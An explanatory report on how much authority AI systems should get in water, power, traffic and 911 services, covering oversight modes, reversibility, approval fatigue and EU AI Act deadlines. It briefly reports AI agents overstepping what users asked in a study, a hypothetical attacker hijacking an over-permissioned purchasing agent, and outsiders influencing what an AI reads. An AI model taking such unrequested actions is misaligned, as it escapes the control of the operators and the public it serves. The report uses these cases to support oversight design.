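# Governing AI systems that act on critical infrastructure and in emergencies

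## Which AI systems this concerns and how infrastructure is controlled

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, communications and emergency services, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and signals. A fault in OT can flood a street or leave a hospital without power, while a fault in an office computer usually wastes time or money.

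Critical infrastructure has long been automated. A protective relay, a device that detects abnormal current, opens a breaker within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, and nobody proposes to make it wait for an operator. Utilities have also used statistical models and some machine learning for years. AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with limited human involvement in each step, are newer. Most people affected by these systems never chose to rely on them, since someone who dials 911, the US emergency number, cannot choose a different provider.

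The main question in designing oversight for such a system is how much it should do alone. Speed can be a safety reason for autonomy, as it is for the relay. Autonomy is also convenient because it saves staff time. This is a much weaker reason for it, although in an understaffed call centre the minutes saved may save lives.

### From the sensor to the business network

Engineers commonly describe an OT site with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the equipment touching the physical process up to the office network. For example, a small water utility might pump treated water to a storage tank on a hill, from which it flows down to homes and fire hydrants. A sensor measures how full the tank is. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, reads the sensor, starts the pump when the tank falls to 40% full, and stops it at 90%. In the control room, an operator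 watches the tank on a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) screen and can change those two numbers or start the pump by hand. The archive of past readings is on the next level up, and the office network is above that.

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts AI uses by these levels.

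| Purdue level | In the water utility | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank sensor, pump motor, valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC that starts and stops the pump | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help to keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA screen for the pumping station | Models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
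| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of readings, maintenance planning | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, work orders, buying electricity | Agents and language models for office work, analysis of OT data |

CISA's list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how widely AI is deployed. In the list, predictive models typically operate at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, well away from physical equipment such as pumps.

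### Kinds of AI, and what each may do

A predictive model turns data into an estimate, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a bearing fails within a month. The estimate can do harm only if somebody acts on it. A learned controller produces commands, and might set the pump's speed every few seconds to hold the pressure steady with the least electricity, whereas the PLC only follows its rule about 40 and 90.

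An agent built on a large language model (LLM), a model that reads and produces text, works toward a goal that someone sets in words, such as finding out why pressure is low in the north of town. It has tools such as a database, the maintenance system and perhaps a login to the SCADA screen, and it chooses its own steps. This makes it hard to list beforehand everything it might do. Testing is also harder because, as CISA notes, LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers.

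How much an AI may do is a separate choice from what kind of AI it is. If any of these systems calculates that a second pump should start, it can advise the operator with a message on the screen, prepare the command for the operator to confirm, or execute the command itself. Human approval means that a person must agree before an action can happen. Under human supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt.

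The difference between approval and supervision matters most when the operator is busy or out of the room. A supervised system goes ahead with its actions unless the operator intervenes, while one that needs approval waits. Approval is often safer, but waiting can also do harm, for example when a pump stays off because nobody approved starting it.

### How an AI with no controls can still move equipment

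An AI can change what the pump does without being connected to it. If a demand model predicts a cool day, the operator may let the tank run low overnight, leaving too little water on the hill if the day turns out hot and a large fire breaks out. Two US power companies, NextEra and Santee Cooper, reported saving $20 million by optimising dispatch (the choice of which power plants run, and how hard) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). Forecasts can save that much only if they change what operators switch on.

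AI systems can also affect equipment through work orders. If a maintenance model schedules a pump for repair and a crew follows the schedule, the pump goes out of service just as it would after a direct command. An agent on the office network that holds an engineer's remote-access password can access whatever the engineer can access remotely, regardless of the agent's level in the diagram.

Seattle is a well-documented case of AI influencing dispatch decisions. *Report finds Seattle 911 calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (Beekman, 2026) describes software from the Danish company Corti that listens to every medical 911 call in the city. Since December 2023, it has sent dispatchers a pop-up message when it detects a caller who might be referred to a nurse-staffed phone line instead of getting an ambulance right away. The software does not send or cancel ambulances itself; dispatchers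 decide, and the Fire Department does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt.

Even so, the department reports that transfers to the nurse line rose 32%, less than the 50% Corti had advertised. Its medical director credited the prompts, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The director had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the line at more similar rates, but that did not happen.

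A transfer can matter a great deal to the patient because the city's normal ambulance arrival standards do not apply to the nurse line. In 2022, before the live prompts began, a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours after a transfer and died without getting care. Her estate is suing. The department has published no figures on whether the AI has helped or harmed callers. It does not track the waits either. FireRescue1 reported that the department leaves this to the ambulance contractor because it considers these calls to have left its own system.

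### What AI does today

Public accounts from power companies mostly describe AI that forecasts, inspects and sorts, while people control the equipment. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, a large US grid operator, wrote that autonomous operation of the grid was not under discussion. PJM has deployed HyperQ, a tool that helps staff review applications to connect new power plants to the grid. The other uses Khan lists, from outage planning to transformer health, are things AI could do for PJM and its members.

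Other deployments look similar. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Consolidated Edison in New York City uses AI in customer service and to find equipment problems early, and that the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US Energy Department officials use AI to look for weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

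Tools closer to live operation are at an earlier stage. In July, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the department is funding AI to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Poor records may be one obstacle to wider use. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quoted an expert who thought that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

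Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, make the bolder claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe, and that people will have fewer chances to intervene in real time. This is in slight tension with PJM's account, but both could be right, since operators can come to depend on a forecast they could not replace at short notice while people still control every switch.

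AI's role in running water systems is much less clear. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their AI uses within 60 days, Utility Dive reported. That suggests the regulator had no such list. Claims about how much of a waterworks AI runs deserve caution until more places have these inventories.

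Some traffic signals have adjusted their timing to passing vehicles for decades, largely by fixed formulas, so a product labeled "adaptive" does not necessarily learn. On the roads, the AI with the most direct physical control is in vehicles, such as the driverless taxis that carry passengers in several US cities.

Emergency call centres seem to have gone furthest in letting AI deal with the public. In New Orleans, a rush-hour crash could bring hundreds of calls about the same wreck, and a caller having a heart attack had to wait behind them. The calls about the wreck are correlated requests, which arrive together because they share a cause, so average rates do not predict them. Correlated requests are a common cause of peak load, the period when demand on the service, the AI or its human overseers is highest.

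*No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), by OPCD, the agency that runs the city's 911 centre, sets out narrow conditions for the AI that has helped with these surges since autumn 2023. The AI answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record. It asks whether the call is about that crash. If the caller gives any answer other than yes, in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a person.

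In Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, the agency's director, Karl Fasold, estimated that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day at a centre about 40% short of full staffing. He also said that during the Bourbon Street terrorist attack, the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that for roughly 20 seconds the centre had the attack recorded as a hit-and-run. The AI is supposed to answer only after someone has reported a crash, so it is unclear why it answered the first two calls, unless a report of an unrelated crash nearby was still open.

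Other centres use AI only on their non-emergency lines. One in Lake County, Indiana, has handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Emergencies can still reach these lines. During a storm in Snohomish County, Washington, the AI on such a line flagged 149 calls as possible emergencies and transferred them to dispatchers, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One caller's husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors. The AI catches some emergencies, but the count of flagged calls doesn't measure how many it missed.

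Some centres use AI only to monitor calls. CISA (2025) reports that software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, alerts supervisors to critical incidents when it detects certain keywords, and that supervisors in North Central Texas were still testing an AI program in early 2025. Other systems had been announced but not launched when the press covered them. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* gave a planned start of 4 December 2026, and *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) described a system that will redirect callers to the right agency.

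### Two kinds of emergency instruction

The term "emergency instruction" has two meanings. One is an urgent order from an authority to a machine or its operator. For example, a police officer might wave a driverless taxi out of a fire engine's way, or a health department might tell the water utility to close its river intake after a chemical spill. The machine or its operator must verify that the order is real, and the equipment must be able to carry it out safely.

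The other is urgent guidance that a machine helps produce for responders or the public. The New Orleans AI, for example, tells callers who are not involved in a crash and have nothing to add that they may hang up. The danger is that people will follow a wrong or badly timed message. A system can be good at obeying orders and poor at giving advice, so its designers need to test the two abilities separately.

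### When stopping is safe

A safe state is a condition of a physical system that avoids harm. A metal-stamping press is usually in a safe state when it is standing still, because it can't crush a hand if it isn't moving.

The safe state for the water utility's pump, by contrast, is probably a steady, moderate flow. If the pump stops for long, the tank drains, hydrants run dry, and dirty water can seep into the mains through leaks once the pressure drops. An abrupt stop can also send a pressure surge down the line and burst a pipe. A vehicle's safe state is off to the side of the road, so it has to keep driving for a few more seconds to get there. If it halts in the middle of a junction, it may protect its own passengers but block an ambulance. Driverless taxis stalled at junctions during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

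An independent limit is a protective device or rule outside the AI that blocks a dangerous action whatever command the AI sends, such as a pressure switch wired directly to the pump's motor. The fallback, which has to be prepared in advance, is the conventional automation or manual procedure that keeps the pump running when the AI fails or is removed. At the pumping station, this could be the PLC's old rule about 40 and 90, provided it wasn't deleted when the learned controller was installed.

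Handover is the transfer of control from the AI to a person or a conventional controller. If the AI stops working when a water main has burst and the tank is down to 30%, the operator needs to know at once which pumps are running and which commands the AI has already sent. If the operator has to work this out from raw readings, the tank may empty before the handover is complete.

Afterwards, staff need a known good state, which is a recorded configuration that has been shown to work and that they can restore. For the pumping station, the record would contain the PLC's program, its start and stop levels, and the date someone last tested them. Without it, staff cannot tell which settings the AI changed.

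## Deciding which actions the AI may take on its own

An AI system at a water utility may read tank levels, book pump repairs and change the chlorine dose. Misreading a tank level is usually harmless, but a wrong chlorine dose can make people across a town ill. A single level of autonomy will therefore be too strict for some actions or too loose for others, so the utility does better to grant authority separately for each action.

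### Listing the actions

The list of actions should cover everything the system could do with its access, including things nobody wants it to do. If an agent writes maintenance reports but its login also lets it change pump settings, changing pump settings belongs on the list until someone removes that access. Forecasts and work orders belong there too, because people act on them.

Banks face a similar task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into twelve classes, ranging from reading records, drafting texts and contacting customers to creating other agents and granting them credentials. Each agent has a set of permitted classes and explicitly prohibited ones. The scheme also requires tests of the whole system, since several agents together may be able to do things that none can do alone. At the water utility, an agent that can mute alarms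 and another that can slow the pumps could together drain the tank without alerting anyone.

Some actions may not need AI. CISA advises infrastructure owners to check whether an established technology already meets their need before they turn to AI. For a small pumping station, the PLC's simple start and stop rule may be enough.

### Five questions for each action

For every action that remains, the utility should write down answers to these questions:

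- What is the worst that a wrong or badly timed action could do?
- Can staff undo it, and how fast?
- How long can the decision wait before the waiting does harm?
- If the action is wrong, what would reveal the error, and how soon?
- Who bears the loss?

A risk assessment can easily list a likely error instead of the worst one. CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the assessment lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A generator failing in a heatwave without any warning from the AI seems much worse.

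An action is often harder to undo than it seems. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for fully restoring what a software agent has changed. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair must already have the power to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Staff can quickly restore a chlorine setting, for example, but people may already have drunk the water.

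Restoring an old state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of whole files, they erased edits that somebody else had made after the copies were saved. Similarly, an operator who resets a PLC to last night's settings may erase a colleague's correction from this morning.

People also disagree about what counts as reversible. One of the two authors reviewed draft ratings for 148 software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the final ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were changed to harder to undo. The exact figures mean little because they come from a single reviewer with a stake in the project. Still, a utility would be sensible to have two people rate each action separately and record their assumptions.

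*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. A person's approval does not make an action easier to undo.

The time available to approve an action should be judged against the time a person needs to review it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, compares the two directly. If a competent reviewer needs five minutes and the process allows two, human approval is not a real option, and the choice is between letting the system act within preset limits and not automating the action.

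An error that nobody notices keeps doing harm. A wrong pump command shows up in the pressure reading within minutes, but a wrong chlorine dose may show up only on the chlorine analyser. If the AI chose the dose because that analyser was faulty, the reading will look normal, so the check has to be independent of whatever misled the AI. The utility should also ask whether an outsider could influence what the AI reads, especially if it processes emails or web pages.

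The five criteria in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* do not include who bears the loss, but this matters a great deal for public services. A manager whose budget gains from dropping a check on an action has a reason to rate that action as safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an AI should not benefit when its output is approved. The same should apply to whoever approves the AI's authority to act.

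The answers then set the most authority that the AI may have:

- If an error would be cheap, quick to show and easy to undo, the AI may act alone.
- If an error could be severe or hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review, a person must approve the action.
- If there is no time for review, the AI may act within limits that people set beforehand, provided that staff can undo the action or an independent check can catch errors. Otherwise the AI should not have the action.
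- If the stakes are high and nobody can check whether the AI is right, it may only advise.

Where more than one of these applies, the utility should follow the strictest. This simplifies the rule in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which also always reserves certain decisions for people, including changing the limits, disabling a control and retraining the model. The paper bases its framework on argument and published measurements, with no new experiment, and leaves each owner to decide what counts as severe. It cautions that physical systems would need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone. Applying the rule to a waterworks therefore extends it beyond what the paper covers, and nobody seems to have tested this.

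### Six actions at the water utility

The table applies the questions to the utility with the tank on the hill. The ratings are illustrative, and a town with one pump and no spare would rate some of these actions more severely.

| Action | Worst consequence | Can staff undo it? | Time to decide | What reveals an error | Who bears the loss | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tank sensor | Slight, if the AI cannot write to the PLC | Nothing to undo | Not an issue | A second gauge | Utility | Acts alone |
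| Send the operator a demand forecast | Tank too low for a large fire | Yes, until the tank runs low | Hours | Actual demand, perhaps too late | Residents | Advises only |
| Book a pump for repair | Too few pumps in a heatwave | Yes, until the crew takes the pump apart | Days | A planner who reads the booking | Residents | Needs approval |
| Change pump speed within a fixed range | Wasted electricity, somewhat low pressure | Yes, in minutes | Seconds to minutes | Pressure gauges | Mostly the utility | Acts alone under supervision |
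| Change the PLC's start and stop levels | Empty or overflowing tank | The setting at once, an empty tank in hours | Hours | Tank level, gradually | Residents | Needs approval |
| Change the chlorine dose | Illness across the town | The setting, but not the water people drank | Usually many minutes | Analyser, hand-held test, laboratory | Residents | Needs approval and a separate measurement |

Letting the AI read a sensor is harmless only if the connection is read-only. CISA recommends designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, so the AI has no standing connection into the network. Giving the AI an ordinary engineering login may be quicker to set up, but the rating in the top row would no longer apply.

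The AI gets more freedom over pump speed than over the PLC's start and stop levels because an engineer has already fixed the range of allowed speeds. The engineer should also limit how quickly the speed may change, to prevent pressure surges. Within those limits, the worst choice wastes electricity and causes some complaints about low water pressure. A new start level changes how much water the town has in reserve, and a mistake may go unnoticed until somebody needs that water.

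Chlorine dosing is already partly automatic. Many plants use conventional controllers that add more chlorine as water flow increases, without an operator approving each adjustment. The action in the table is changing the target dose. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make the water harmful. Laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, but water usually takes a while to travel from the dosing point to the first tap, so there is normally time for an operator to take a hand-held reading before agreeing to a change. Looking only at the data the AI used would add very little to the check.

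The utility should also rate combinations of actions. A low forecast, a pump away for repair and a reduced start level are each tolerable, but together on a hot evening they could leave the hydrants dry.

### Four modes of oversight

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe four ways of dividing work between people and AI in critical infrastructure. In one, full automation, the system runs without routine human involvement, within preset safety constraints and with a fallback. They consider this suitable for routine operation and for jobs where people are too slow, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds or stopping one electrical failure from causing others.

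They recommend a "human-on-the-loop" mode, in which people supervise the AI, for predictive maintenance and steady operation. They recommend "human-in-the-loop", in which people approve the AI's actions, for restoring service after an outage, reconfiguring the network and other decisions in which an error could cause major harm. "Human-in-command" is for disasters and other crises that require political, legal or ethical trade-offs. In this mode, people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and the AI works only within them.

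At the water utility, the AI would adjust pump speed under human supervision but would need human approval to change chlorine dosing. Human command would be needed if the river were contaminated and the choice was between sending a hospital water that might be unsafe and sending it none.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure to use several modes at once and switch between them. They also assign modes to whole sectors, mainly for robots. For robots that inspect pipes and dams, they recommend supervision during routine inspection and approval where a decision affects safety or continuity of service. A designer still has to choose a mode for each action, because even a single pumping station contains actions that belong in different modes.

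Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment or simulation, and they give no thresholds for changing modes. It is therefore unknown how well a supervisor would notice a fault and interrupt in time, or whether staff can switch from supervision to approval during an emergency without losing track of who is in control.

They also acknowledge that AI may fail in a crisis because events go beyond what its designers modelled, while stress, information overload and bias make human decisions worse. They recommend simulation-based training and exercises, but it is an open question how much these would help people command an AI in a crisis.

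### What the security agencies advise

CISA's December 2025 guidance concludes that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because these models can produce plausible but false information. It also tells owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where an AI does change control logic, the guidance recommends triggers that bring in a person, such as safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors.

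Because the guidance uses the word "limit" rather than "forbid", it leaves room for a learned controller that adjusts pump speed within a narrow range, but almost none for an LLM agent that decides how much chlorine is safe.

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The document mainly concerns AI agents in ordinary IT systems, but its intended readers include critical infrastructure operators. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

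Several of its recommendations fit with granting authority action by action. ASD's ACSC wants organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have people rather than the agent decide when an action needs approval. An agent with permission for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work without a person's agreement. Organisations should widen an agent's access in stages and take it back after failures. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

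Taken literally, this would limit an agent at the water utility to reading data and perhaps drafting forecasts and work orders for people to check. Both documents are voluntary. CISA says so explicitly, and ASD's ACSC only makes recommendations, so binding duties have to come from legislation and regulators.

AI models have improved quickly since December 2025, so a utility may reasonably wonder whether the advice about LLMs is out of date. But as a model's errors become rarer, it takes longer to measure their rate, which is a serious problem for actions that could do great harm.

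### What dropping an approval step really costs

Suppose an AI proposes changes to the chlorine dose and an operator approves each one. The checks take four hours of staff time a day at $50 an hour, which comes to $73,000 a year. The AI has worked well for two years, nobody remembers the last time an operator refused a change, and a manager suggests dropping the approval step. Suppose also that a serious dosing failure would cost $50 million in illness, lost business, emergency supplies and lawsuits. All these numbers are invented.

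On money alone, the change pays only if the extra risk costs less than the saving. The break-even point is

73,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.00146.

If the yearly chance of a serious failure rises by 0.146 percentage points, or about one extra failure every 685 years, the saving is gone.

Two years without a serious failure cannot rule out an increase that small. If *p* is the yearly chance of a serious failure that the operator would have prevented, the chance of seeing no such failure in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must fall below 5%. When *p* is small, that takes about 3/*p* years, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For *p* = 0.00146, it gives about 2,055 years without such a failure.

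These are system-years, so 100 utilities running the same system could collect them in a little over 20 years. They could keep the approval step while doing so, by counting the dangerous changes that operators refuse. But the calculation assumes that the systems are alike, don't change and fail independently. A major software update arguably restarts the count, and a flaw shared by all 100 systems could cause failures at every utility in the same week.

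The result depends heavily on what a failure costs. If the worst mistake in controlling pump speed costs $500,000, the same saving covers an increase of 14.6 percentage points. About 20 failure-free system-years are enough to rule out an increase that large, and ten utilities could collect them in two years. Experience can therefore justify more autonomy for actions with modest consequences, but by itself it is close to useless for rare disasters. For those, engineers need other grounds for confidence, such as a device that makes a dangerous dose physically impossible.

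The same argument counts against the approval step. The utility cannot show from its records that the operator's check lowers the risk by 0.146 percentage points, and the check may not lower the risk at all if operators approve everything out of habit. Operating data alone cannot settle the question either way, so someone has to carry the burden of proof.

A good reason to put that burden on whoever wants to remove the check is that the utility gets the $73,000, while most of the $50 million in damage would fall on residents, who had no say. If the utility would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, the change looks profitable to it until the risk rises by 1.46 percentage points, ten times the break-even point when all the damage is counted. A manager acting in good faith could therefore calculate the utility's finances correctly and still make a choice that is bad for the town.

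The calculation also assumes that the utility could reverse the decision next year for free, which Pendleton and colleagues dispute in their December 2026 report for Carnegie. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to reverse course, and warn that fixing problems later may become prohibitively expensive. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

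This forecast could plausibly come true at a waterworks. Once operators stopped checking doses, they would get out of practice, and CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI. The four hours a day they had spent on checks would go to other work. Three years later, the utility would have to hire and train people to bring the checks back, and its budget would no longer cover that job.

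People can also remove a check for convenience, without anyone making a formal decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and people's files. Automatic approval was part of the problem in 80 of them. Some users had turned off approval prompts altogether because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

ASD's ACSC describes a fictional company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments.

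### The case for letting the AI act

There are strong reasons to give an AI more authority, including safety. Some faults need a response within milliseconds. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) uses the term "governance latency gap" for situations in which safe operation requires action faster than people can authorise it. In its example, a power grid under cyberattack may need to isolate a compromised substation at once, but the approval procedures take minutes.

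One proposal is for people to decide beforehand what the AI may do on its own. Engineers would list the actions the system may take, the equipment it must never touch, how long its authority lasts before a person has to renew it, and what it falls back on if its sensors fail. The system would also have to hand the matter to a person, or restrict itself to a safer mode, when the time it has been acting, its confidence, the risk, or the effect on outsiders crosses a preset threshold. This is similar to letting an AI control pump speed within a fixed range.

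The grid example is a simplified, hypothetical scenario, and it gives the AI less autonomy than the headline suggests. The AI isolates parts of the computer network, but it needs human authorisation to change relay settings or operate physical switches. Yazdinejad and colleagues also describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

The need for speed is also a better argument for automation than for AI agents. An LLM often takes seconds to answer, so it is poorly suited to jobs that must finish in milliseconds. A protective relay, a fixed rule or a small learned model can be fast enough. Anyone who proposes AI for such a job still has to show that it works better than the relay.

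Delay can be dangerous over longer periods too. Suppose a sensor detects a chemical in the river at 3 a.m. and the operator on call needs 20 minutes to respond. With a full tank on the hill, the town can manage for hours without the river, so it is probably safer to let the AI close the intake immediately. The utility can let the AI close the intake but not reopen it, because a false all-clear would send contaminated water into the town and there is time for a person to check. Even the authority to close it needs a condition, because with a low tank and a large fire, cutting off the supply could be the greater danger.

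Another argument is that people can fall into approving actions without checking them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. All three companies offer AI agents and may benefit from requiring fewer approvals, but independent evidence supports their concern.

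In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds oversaw an AI agent during a simulated day of everyday digital tasks. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 overstepping actions, about 40%. Trained operators at a waterworks might do better, but they would also face far more than 18 requests.

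The same result means that approval stopped about 60% of the bad actions, so dropping it would give up a lot of protection. An automated reviewer stopped about 54%. People who wrote their own rules in advance did worst, at about 40%, largely because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. If a utility wants to replace approvals with advance limits, those limits need to decide cases without asking the operator. "The AI must never change the dose by more than this amount" does that, while "ask the operator about large changes" still relies on approvals.

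*Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that when an AI takes many actions within firm limits, checking a sample of them will catch more errors than approving each one. This is plausible, but the author presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. It also applies best to actions that staff can undo. If an AI adds the wrong amount of chlorine to drinking water, a later check might find the error only after people have drunk the water.

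Dropping the approval step might prevent more harm than it causes if staff used the four saved hours a day to repair leaks or test the backup pump. But utilities very often cut the saved hours from the budget, so the utility should say how it will use them and give evidence when it counts them as a safety benefit.

### What convenience may decide

The utility should set its failure requirements before considering savings. These would include the highest acceptable yearly chance of serious harm, how soon an error must be detected, and how long the service must be able to run without the AI. The utility may then use cost and ease of use to choose among the designs that meet the requirements. CISA's fictional generator assessment has omissions, but it does list safety and security requirements separately from its targets for lower maintenance costs and less downtime.

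An operator could approve every change to pump speed, or the AI could adjust the speed on its own within a fixed range. If both designs meet the requirements, the utility should choose the cheaper one.

Dropping the approval step for chlorine does not qualify, because nobody can show that it is safe enough, but a different design might. Engineers could define a band of doses so narrow that nobody would fall ill even if the AI always chose the worst dose in it, with equipment outside the AI to enforce the band. The AI could then adjust the dose within the band on its own and would need the operator's approval only to go outside it. If that cut the checks from four hours a day to one, the utility would save almost $55,000 of the original $73,000, and the operator would have fewer requests to consider and more time for each.

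## What the law requires and who answers for the system

A water utility that lets an AI choose the chlorine dose still has to supply safe water. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caps chlorine in tap water at a yearly average of 4 milligrams per litre. A plant that treats river water may not let the level entering the mains stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. These limits are the same whether a human operator, a programmable logic controller or a learned controller picks the dose. Most of the duties that bind infrastructure operators in December 2026 also govern the service and predate AI agents.

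Fewer laws cover AI itself. The European Union has the most detailed one, but the parts that matter most to utilities and emergency services do not apply until December 2027.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

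According to the regulation's preamble, the supplier determines the intended purpose, and a system meant only for purposes such as performance, automation or convenience has no safety function. A controller marketed as a way to cut a pumping station's electricity bill would therefore not meet the first half of the definition. It could still meet the second half, because a bad command might burst a main or leave hydrants without water.

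The preamble to the original Act makes this less clear. It describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Read literally, that excludes the controller that keeps the pumps running, although its failure could do more damage than a monitor's. It is unclear how regulators will settle this. Suppliers have an incentive to describe their products as energy savers, so an owner should judge a system by what happens when it fails.

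The Act is clearer about emergency calls. It treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify these calls, or to dispatch police, fire or ambulance crews or set their priority, whether or not it is a safety component. The Corti software in Seattle would probably be high-risk if a European city used it, even though dispatchers make the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence decisions, but a supplier would struggle to claim this exemption if it advertises how much its software changes dispatchers' choices.

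AI on non-emergency lines is a harder case. Its purpose may be to handle noise complaints, but if it also flags possible emergencies, as in Snohomish County, that looks a lot like classifying emergency calls.

### When the EU's duties start

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
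| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, including utilities and emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for utilities would have applied. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older summaries of the Act are therefore unreliable on dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

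The law also exempts older designs. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that sells a dosing controller to a single town in November 2027 could go on selling it for years. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, which would apply to many city-run emergency centres. Anyone buying a system before then should write the high-risk requirements into the contract.

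Under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, larger operators in energy, transport and drinking water must already manage risks to their computer systems. They must also send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. National laws implement these duties, so details vary by country. The duties cover an AI's computers and connections but set no standard for the quality of its decisions.

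### What the high-risk rules will demand

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight has to match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and the article does not require a person to approve every action. Human supervision could therefore be enough for a system that controls pump speed. The stop procedure halts the AI system, so the designer still has to work out what the pump does next.

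Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must state how accurate the system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this but does not require them in every case, so an owner could buy a compliant system and still have no tested way of running the waterworks without it.

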